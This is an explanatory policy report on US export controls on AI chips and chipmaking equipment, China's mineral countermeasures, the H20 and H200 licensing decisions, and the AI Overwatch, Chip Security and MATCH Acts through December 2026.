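# Export controls on AI chips and on the rest of the hardware supply chain: what has shaped US-China competition in computing power

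## How AI computing power is made and how export controls restrict it

An export control requires a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to limit China's access to the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. China has responded with controls on minerals that chipmakers need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. Congress may soon take over part of that work. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 lawmakers had cleared three bills on chips and chipmaking machines for the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a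 century.

BIS (2023) justified widening the chip controls by citing China's use of advanced chips for weapons, military AI and mass surveillance. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, stated a wider aim. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes her as saying that America was a couple of years ahead of China and would not let it catch up. This aim is harder to meet because it depends on China's total computing power, meaning the amount of calculation its companies can buy, build or rent. It therefore raises the question of whether restricting advanced chips and the machines that make them is enough, or whether a government must also control other inputs.

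Supporters of narrow controls argue that restricting chips and chipmaking machines is enough, since the other inputs are of little use without them. Supporters of broad controls expect China to use any channel left open to make up for what it loses. A third group would loosen the existing rules because it thinks they take Chinese customers away from American firms and speed up China's efforts to replace those firms.

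### From minerals to a powered data center

The inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer, according to an estimate from the consulting firm Accenture, cited by CSIS. Nvidia's H200, a recent AI chip, can serve as a representative example.

Making AI hardware starts with silicon, industrial chemicals and a few minor metals. China is the dominant producer of several of these metals, which gives it leverage over the United States. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban is suspended until January 27, 2027, but that China's general licensing requirement remains in force.

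Nvidia's engineers then design the chip with electronic design automation (EDA), the software needed to lay out billions of transistors. The main suppliers, Cadence and Synopsys, are American, and MacroPolo, a China research group, found no Chinese substitute for their software in designing the most advanced chips. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) cites industry figures showing that the United States accounts for 51% of world chip design and 68% of design software and licensed circuit blocks. Washington can in principle cut China off at this stage. But ETO's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, from a Georgetown University research project, points out a weakness in such controls: software and licensed designs are easier to move and reuse than machines.

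A factory, or fab, makes chips from the design. Each silicon wafer passes through hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, these machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. Their makers include the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuits and cost up to nearly $400 million each. Together, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands can cut off China's supply of chipmaking machines, and China has no comparable leverage over them at this stage of production.

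Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it hires a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes the H200. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all contract chips, including simple ones for household appliances, so they overstate SMIC's position in AI. Taiwan can deny China this service, and so can the United States, by a legal route described below.

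A foundry produces dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. A die is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM, so the two countries can cut China off from it. All three companies have effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

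A packaging firm, or the foundry itself, then joins the die and memory into a finished chip. China is stronger in ordinary packaging than at any other stage. MacroPolo puts China's share at 25% and the American share at 20%, and the Chinese firm JCET is among the leaders. Neither country could stop the other at this stage. The denser packaging that AI chips need is scarcer, and TSMC does much of it.

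Finally, an operator installs thousands of finished chips in a data center and connects them to a power supply. The United States and China each generate their own electricity, so neither can cut off the other's supply.

The tightest bottlenecks in this chain are abroad, which is awkward for Washington. The only maker of EUV machines, the leading foundry and two of the three memory suppliers are all companies under foreign governments.

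### What a license requirement does

CSIS sorts the American controls into four kinds, by whether they restrict a product, a buyer, a use or a service. One sale can fall under several kinds.

The product controls are based on the Commerce Control List, which gives every sensitive item a code. AI chips above certain performance thresholds have the code 3A090. Sellers need a license to export a listed item to some destinations, so the effect of listing depends on how BIS judges applications. In October 2023, BIS set a presumption of denial for AI chips going to China, meaning it would refuse a license unless it saw a special reason to approve one. It set a presumption of approval for most other destinations on its list of destinations. CSIS describes the license requirement for China as a ban in practice.

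BIS can change how it reviews license applications without changing the control list. The most important change in American policy on chip sales to China in 2026 was of this kind. In January, BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires that the sale not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screen its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the product.

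The Entity List names foreign organizations that sellers need a license to supply, including the phone and chip company Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. For years, a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying if it was not itself listed. BIS tried to close that gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which covers any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed firms. Their stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another is covered, as National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains. Control without ownership, such as through board seats, does not trigger the rule. BIS has suspended the rule until January 10, 2027 as part of a trade truce with China.

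End-use controls apply even to goods that are not on any control list. The rules of October 2022 required a license for items bound for the production of "advanced-node" chips in China, which BIS then defined as logic chips at 16 nanometers or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. An unlisted machine could therefore go without a license to a Chinese fab that made simple chips for cars, but the same machine needed a license if the fab made 7-nanometer processors. This kind of control is the hardest to police because it depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know about the customer, and because, as IAPS notes, BIS can inspect a site in China only with the permission of the Chinese authorities.

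BIS applied the same idea to rented computing in November 2026. Sellers now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in American rules. That threshold equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips already in place, so the operator of a foreign data center needs authorization if it starts renting them out in this way.

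Since October 2022, the service controls have required American citizens and companies to get a license to support advanced chip production in China, even when every machine and part involved is foreign.

### How American law reaches goods made abroad

If a Taiwanese foundry makes an AI chip for a Chinese customer and ships it straight to Shanghai, the United States still claims control over the sale, even though no American company is a party to it. It does so through the foreign direct product rule, which BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out as a series of tests.

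The first test is how the foundry made the chip. American law can apply if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if any essential piece of equipment in the plant that made it is such a product. Testing equipment counts as essential. One American-designed machine on the production line can therefore be enough, and practically every advanced fab has one. The second test is whether BIS controls that kind of chip. The third is whether the chip is going to China or certain other countries, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. If the chip meets all three tests, the Taiwanese foundry needs a license from Washington.

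Other versions of the rule have different tests. For certain firms on the Entity List, a foreign product falls under American law even if it is not an advanced chip, as long as it was made using the specified technology or equipment and the listed firm is the buyer, a middleman or the final user.

In December 2024, after finding that Chinese chipmakers were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology, BIS extended the rule to machines that contain a chip made with American tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tells exporters to presume that any chip meets that description. CSIS reads this as treating effectively all chips worldwide as American in origin, and every modern chipmaking machine contains chips.

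BIS then chose not to use most of that reach. It exempted machines shipped from a list of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because those governments can impose their own controls. South Korea is not on the list, but it can gain an exemption by adopting equivalent rules.

### Why allied governments matter

The exemptions follow from American officials' early worry that unilateral controls would lose effect over time if other countries did not join, as one official told Reuters after the October 2022 rules. Allied governments can list machines and require licenses for them, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023. But CSIS found that no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, that none has publicly put Chinese AI or chip firms under controls like those of the Entity List, and that allied controls on services cover only those related to weapons of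 mass destruction.

Companies can avoid export controls that only list products by making those products abroad, as happened in a dispute between two American allies. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licenses for several chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese producers moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not reach. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS attributed this to the lack of a rule on foreign-made goods.

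Delay also weakens export controls by giving buyers time to stockpile. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but the controls took effect only in July and September. Chinese imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, and most of the machines came from those two countries. The timing and origin of the imports suggest stockpiling, although some of the growth might have happened anyway because Chinese fabs were expanding.

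The Wassenaar Arrangement, a treaty-like body dating from 1996 in which more than forty states agree on common lists of sensitive goods, cannot coordinate these controls. Every member must consent to an addition, and Russia is a member. Members can usually add items only once a year, and a new entry can take up to three years even when nobody objects. The founding document also rules out measures directed against any particular state, so a control aimed at China would breach the arrangement even if Russia agreed to it. The remaining option is for the United States to bargain directly with a few governments and threaten to use the foreign direct product rule. The MATCH Act, one of the three bills in the defense package, would establish a procedure in which American officials first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies directly.

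### An identity for China's computing power

One piece of arithmetic helps to keep the separate controls in proportion. Over any given year:

**Computing power newly available to China = legal imports + smuggled chips + rented chips abroad + domestic production**

**Domestic production = whichever is scarcer, usable dies or the memory to go with them**

A usable die is one that works after manufacturing, and many do not. The second line includes "whichever is scarcer" because an AI chip needs both a die and memory.

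The numbers below are invented. One unit is the computing power of a fixed number of H100 chips. Dies and memory are measured by how many units each could support.

| Case | Legal imports | Smuggled | Rented abroad | Dies | Memory | Domestic production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Ban on chip sales, buyers do not react | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
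| Ban on chip sales, buyers smuggle and rent more | 0 | 20 | 45 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 95 |
| Tool controls halve the dies | 40 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 95 |
| Memory controls halve the memory | 40 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 85 |
| Both tool and memory controls | 40 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 85 |

The sales ban would remove 40 units if buyers had no other channels, but it removes only 5 once they find some. Halving China's supply of dies also removes only 5 units, because memory was already the tighter limit. Halving its memory supply removes 15. Once memory is that short, the tool controls have no further effect, though they would matter again if China learned to make more memory.

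Something like the third row has happened. As American rules closed the Chinese market, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centers there rented computing power to Chinese firms, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had earlier left room for such rentals by advising that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

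The identity is true by definition, so it cannot predict how far smuggling or renting will grow when legal sales fall. It also treats the four sources as interchangeable, though they are not fully so. A smuggled chip stays in China for its working life, whereas a foreign provider can end a rental contract when the law changes. The identity also counts chips without accounting for the electricity needed to run them.

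### Main measures, 2019 to December 2026

Several of the measures below never took full effect. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes an exchange that November in which the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule and China suspended the rare-earth controls it had announced a month earlier. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports China's latest extension of that suspension.

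| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | United States | Adds Huawei to the Entity List |
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks sales of EUV machines to China at American urging |
| May 2020 | United States | Extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei |
| December 2020 | China | Export Control Law takes effect |
| December 2020 | United States | Adds SMIC to the Entity List |
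| October 2022 | United States | Restricts advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and American support for advanced fabs in China |
| December 2022 | United States | Adds YMTC to the Entity List |
| July 2023 | Japan | License requirement for 23 types of chipmaking equipment takes effect |
| August 2023 | China | License requirement for gallium and germanium takes effect |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | License requirement for additional chipmaking machines takes effect |
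| October 2023 | United States | Widens the controls on chips and machines and extends them to more countries |
| December 2024 | United States | Adds 140 companies to the Entity List, restricts HBM and expands the foreign direct product rule |
| December 2024 | China | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| January 2025 | United States | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule and a due-diligence rule for foundries |
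| April 2025 | China | Imposes controls on seven rare earth elements |
| April 2025 | United States | Requires licenses for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May 2025 | United States | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May–July 2025 | United States | Restricts sales of chip design software to China, then lifts the restriction |
| September 2025 | United States | Issues the Affiliates Rule |
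| October 2025 | China | Expands its rare-earth controls, including to goods made abroad |
| November 2025 | Both | Suspend the Affiliates Rule, the October rare-earth controls and the mineral export ban |
| January 2026 | United States | Moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China |
| April 2026 | United States | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act |
| November 9, 2026 | Both | Extend the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and the October rare-earth controls to January 10, 2027 |
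| November 19, 2026 | United States | Remote-access rule takes effect; BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |
| November 24, 2026 | China | Extends the suspension of its mineral export ban to January 27, 2027 |
| December 3, 2026 | United States | Last congressional sign-off for adding the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the defense bill |

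## Limits on selling finished AI chips to China

In October 2022, the US government first limited what Nvidia may sell to Chinese customers, and it has changed those limits four times since. It tightened them in October 2023 and April 2025, then loosened them in July 2025 and again at the turn of 2026. Most of the chips Nvidia designed for China in those years can be understood only in light of the thresholds in force at the time.

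### How the rules measure a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. AI chips can work on long, precise numbers or on short, rough ones, and when the length halves the speed usually doubles. Multiplying by the length cancels this out, so a seller cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both routes lead to the same TPP:

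**312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992**

If a chip's score varies with precision, the highest score counts. The speeds are theoretical peaks and exclude the doubling that chipmakers often advertise for data containing many zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimeters. The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. If the rules limited only TPP, a company could design a small, efficient chip that stays below the limit and sell customers several of them in place of one large chip. Limiting density as well makes this harder, because such a chip has a modest TPP but a high density. Only logic silicon made at roughly 16 nanometers or finer counts toward the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

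The table applies both formulas to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications for the data-center versions. It also lists how fast each chip exchanges data with other chips and how fast it reads its own memory, both in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Neither formula includes these speeds.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
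|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### How Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20

Under the October 2022 test, a chip needed a license only if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more and links to other chips running at 600 GB/s or more. Link speed matters because training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. The A100 met both conditions, with links running at exactly 600 GB/s, and the H100 easily exceeded both thresholds.

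Nvidia sold a version of the H100 in China as the H800, with the links between chips slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800's total processing performance (TPP) was more than three times the threshold, but the controls did not cover it because they applied only to chips that also had faster links. Each chip computed as fast as an H100, though large clusters were somewhat less efficient. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report.

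In October 2023, after long consultation with its industry advisory committees over the parameters, BIS replaced the old test with two bands that left out link speed. It said the bands were partly meant to simplify the calculations.

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
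| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that fits any row needs a license, but BIS created an exception that let sellers ship some chips, including those in the lower band, after notifying the agency in advance. The H800 falls in the first row, so Nvidia had to stop selling it.

Its replacement, the H20, fits none of the rows. Nvidia kept a full-size die but cut its processing speed until the TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 in the third row. The same cut lowered the performance density to 2.9, just under the 3.2 in the last row. Because the rules no longer counted the speed of links between chips, Nvidia could restore that speed to 900 GB/s.

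The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 by TPP, but the H20 can be better for running a finished model, as opposed to training one. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, an H20 reading 4,000 GB/s can go through them at most 57 times a second, and an H100 reading 3,350 GB/s at most 48 times. Serving many users at once changes the comparison, because the chip does more calculations each time it reads the parameters. TPP does not measure memory speed, so the 2023 rules still allowed sales of chips well suited to running models, a use that has since become much more important.

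### Four decisions in nine months

The Trump administration closed that gap in April 2025 without changing the published thresholds. It told Nvidia directly that exporting the H20 to China would require a license "for the indefinite future," citing the risk that buyers would use the chip in a supercomputer there (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025). The same restriction applied to the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

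The reference to supercomputers has a legal basis in American rules, which restrict even uncontrolled chips if they are going into a Chinese supercomputer. A cluster qualifies as one if it can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within a limited space. By Nvidia's figures, about 4,500 H20s would reach that threshold. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, pointed to reports that the Chinese company Tencent had used H20s to train a large model that probably needed a cluster of that size.

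Moolenaar wrote in July 2025 because the administration had just reversed itself and let sales of the H20 and MI308 resume. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes the H20 as a huge commercial success in China, partly because Chinese engineers prefer Nvidia's software.

In August the president required that 15% of the revenue from licensed sales go to the government. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) repeats the figure but misidentifies the chip on sale that summer as the H200; it was the H20. The legal basis for the requirement is uncertain, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law of 2018 forbids fees for license applications. In *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine whether the government has authority to receive such proceeds.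 It also relayed a complaint from former officials that Washington had always refused Beijing's requests to bargain over national security controls.

The largest change came in December 2025, when Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% cut. The H200 has the H100's processor with faster memory. Each H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H20 and a fifth more memory bandwidth. Trump argued that the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

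Congress had meanwhile considered the GAIN AI Act, a bill by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren that would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Eastland recounts that Nvidia, with White House backing, then led a successful lobbying campaign to remove it from the final version. Part of its content returned in January 2026 through a different measure.

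### The rule of January 15, 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the president's announcement. A license application for China or Macau now gets case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is well under both limits. The MI325X barely qualifies, since it performs 1,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 20,912, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well outside the limits. The B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000, so an application to sell it in China still faces a presumption of denial.

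The license policy adds a ceiling on memory bandwidth, which addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed. The rest of the rule requires the seller to make promises and support them with evidence.

The volume cap limits a product's total exports to China and Macau to 50% of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in TPP for each product, from the day the chip first went on sale in the United States until the day of the application. If a company had shipped a million units of a chip to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The long counting period favors older products, which have had years of American sales. A chip like the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has no American sales, so its cap is zero. The formula therefore ends the practice of designing special versions for China, at least for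 chips fast enough to fall under the rule.

Sellers must also certify that exports will not delay any American order for any of their advanced chips or divert foundry capacity away from American users. This requirement resembles the GAIN AI Act, and Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credits that bill for it. It was also the part of the rule most open to doubt when the rule appeared. According to a letter to the Commerce Department from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to make the rest, using memory that was already scarce. The committee concluded that as long as the shortage lasted, filling Chinese orders would mean taking memory from American ones. If so, an honest certification would have limited exports to roughly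 what Nvidia already had in stock.

The independent American laboratory that tests each shipment before export checks the chips' speed, memory and links, and it may test a sample instead of every chip. Sending chips from a Taiwanese foundry through an American laboratory also gives Washington a convenient place to collect its 25%. The test shows only what a chip can do, so BIS relies on the buyer's own procedures to control where the chip goes afterward. The buyer must describe its physical security, screen its cloud customers, and keep military users from renting the chips. A buyer that rents out the chips must also agree not to give models trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

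The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. If Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, wanted H200s for a data center in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial of the license.

### From license to data center

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026) showed in detail for the first time how BIS used its new discretion. Mast, a Florida Republican, used a power in the export-control law to publish confidential license records on November 19, 2026. The records cover applications from December 2025 through May 2026 for a total of 3.4 million chips. BIS approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter.

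Those figures are for chips that companies were allowed to ship. In much of the argument over the H200, people have confused them with the number of chips that arrived, and neither measures how many are running.

| Stage | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved | 879,868 in the same period |
| Shipped | None by May 2026; "very few" by July; Nvidia had stopped by November |
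| Installed and running | No public count |

The approvals went to large buyers, including Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), the search company Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000), according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies that it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips, a share that Chris McGuire, a former American official, called "astonishing," according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The records also show that single approvals were often for 75,000 chips. Nvidia got permission to sell 75,000 H200s each to Tencent and Alibaba, and AMD got permission to sell a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary, according to Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The records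 list these orders as "not shipped."

If every approved chip had reached China, legal imports would have risen by at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, since the H200 matches the H100 in TPP and the MI325X exceeds it by about a third. Far fewer chips arrived. In December 2025, Nvidia hoped to ship a first batch of 40,000 to 80,000 H200s before the Lunar New Year in mid-February. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that by May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy chips, but none had received any. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few compared with the licenses. In November, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

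Beijing has also limited sales of Nvidia's chips in China. At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. That September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the largest Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia product made for their market. China approved imports of the H200 but also limited them, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. These actions fit a long-standing policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that China tends to restrict foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms become able to supply it.

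It is hard to say how much of the shortfall Beijing caused. Orders with an American license still went undelivered in May, so a refusal by BIS cannot have held them up. The license conditions might have, since Nvidia called them strict and said they allowed only limited volumes. Nvidia also had little reason to wait for a difficult customer, because its customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. Its public statement gave no reason for stopping.

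Some legal sales of other chips continued. Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region during the three months to October 2026, Eastland reports, although the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Even a small number of H200s may matter more than their share of the licenses suggests. FDD, a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, argues in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026) that such sales provide a quality of chip that Chinese chipmakers cannot yet match. Nvidia's first planned shipment would have been at least 40,000 chips, about twenty times the number that DeepSeek used for V3. But nobody outside the companies and the two governments knows whether "very few" means hundreds of chips or tens of thousands, so the argument cannot be tested on public evidence.

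### Why a fixed threshold ages

In 2022, BIS set its performance limit at 4,800, slightly below the A100. The B200 is more than seven times as fast as the A100. The limit originally covered only the newest chips, but it now also covers chips that American data centers are retiring.

Chipmakers judge whether a limit on chip speed has become too strict by comparing it with their own products, more of which it bans from sale every year. For a government trying to hold back China's computing power, the better comparison is with the chips Chinese buyers can get at home. Once Chinese factories can make chips as fast as the banned ones, the limit reduces only the number of such chips that buyers can get, not the speed available to them.

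The H200 decision instead tied the limit to the best American chips, allowing Chinese customers to buy chips one generation behind Blackwell. Such a limit rises whenever Nvidia improves its products, even if Chinese firms make no progress. According to Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, and the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. If Washington always allowed chips with a third of the best American performance, a sixfold gap would let Chinese buyers import chips twice as powerful as Huawei's. With a gap of 17 times, the same rule would let them import chips nearly six times as powerful.

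In a July 2025 letter, Moolenaar proposed basing the ceiling instead on the most powerful chip that China can produce in volume. BIS would identify that chip, set the ceiling slightly above it, and raise the ceiling as Chinese production improves. American companies could then compete for Chinese customers without selling them chips much better than Huawei's. Moolenaar opposed selling the H20 to China because, in his view, it far outperformed anything that Chinese firms could make.

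Tying the ceiling to Chinese chips is a reasonable idea, but it requires a good measure of their performance, and TPP is a poor one. Huawei's Ascend 910B reportedly performs more than 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it about twice the TPP of the H20. By that measure, BIS should have allowed exports of the H20. Moolenaar objected mainly to the H20's memory, so the ceiling would have to cover memory bandwidth too. Officials would also have to know what Chinese factories produce, which China has good reason to conceal. The letter's figure of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2025 was based on the assumption that production had stayed the same as the year before.

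Limiting the performance of chips sold to China doesn't limit their quantity, which is the harder problem. If China can make only 200,000 chips of a certain quality, importing a million more of the same quality would multiply its supply by six without exceeding the performance limit. The rules therefore need to limit volume as well. The January 2026 rule does, but it ties the volume limit to American sales, which don't measure how many chips China is short of.

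### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from BIS. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, days after the H200 announcement. It would require the administration to notify lawmakers before approving a chip export and give them time to object, much as Congress reviews major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill 42 to 2 the following month (Roll Call, 2026), despite opposition from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Sacks endorsed the complaint that it would limit the president's authority. Mast replied that critics were repeating Nvidia's talking points.

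In June, Mast (2026) offered a detailed version for the House defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It sorts data-center chips into "covered" ones, which BIS may license for China, and "restricted" ones, which BIS must refuse to license.

A chip is covered if it exceeds thresholds like those of October 2023, or if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 GB/s. The bandwidth condition covers the H20, which no published threshold on speed had covered. A chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 21,000, or if its performance density is at least 21 and its TPP is at least 1,600. These limits restrict Blackwell but not the H200, which has a performance density of 19.4.

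A further clause restricts any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that exceeds the 2023 thresholds on speed and density, even if it is slower than an H200. Nvidia therefore could not sell a cut-down Blackwell with a TPP of 20,000. It could still apply to sell a new chip built like the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, a low density and very fast memory, because the clause does not cover memory.

For covered chips, BIS would have to send each proposed license to Congress at least 30 days before approving it, along with a set of certifications. One is that the buyer has not supported the Chinese military, intelligence services or surveillance, and will not do so even indirectly. An official seems unlikely to certify this for Tencent or Alibaba while the Pentagon has them on its list. The certification requirement may restrict sales more than Congress's power to object, because Congress would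 have to enact a joint resolution within the 30 days to stop a license. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

Mast's text would also have canceled every existing license and frozen new ones until two weeks after the administration delivered a strategy for competing with China in AI. It set no deadline for the strategy, so the freeze could have lasted as long as officials took to write it. The strategy would have to estimate Chinese chip production in 2026 and 2027 and judge whether access to American chips would lead China to slow its own efforts. BIS could not adjust the thresholds until two years after that. Congress would thus collect some of the information that Moolenaar's moving ceiling requires, but would fix the thresholds in law in the meantime.

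The Senate's version is milder. As Banks described it in July, it bans the most advanced chips for 18 months and requires certifications close to those in the January rule, that exports won't harm American supply, divert foundry capacity, or give unauthorized users remote access. Banks presented it as support for Trump's existing policy, which is accurate for Blackwell, since Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have those chips. But changing a statute takes another act of Congress, whereas BIS can rewrite a rule in a day, as it did with the H200.

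### Where the defense bill stands

The sponsors of the AI Overwatch Act and two other export-control bills want all three included in this year's defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking chips sent abroad, to make smuggling harder, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill 18 to 9 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. In July, senators added the three measures to a package of amendments, but on July 23 they withdrew the motion to take up the bill, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the version the House passed contained no comparable limits on chips. The outcome therefore depended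 on private negotiations between the two chambers, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped a year earlier.

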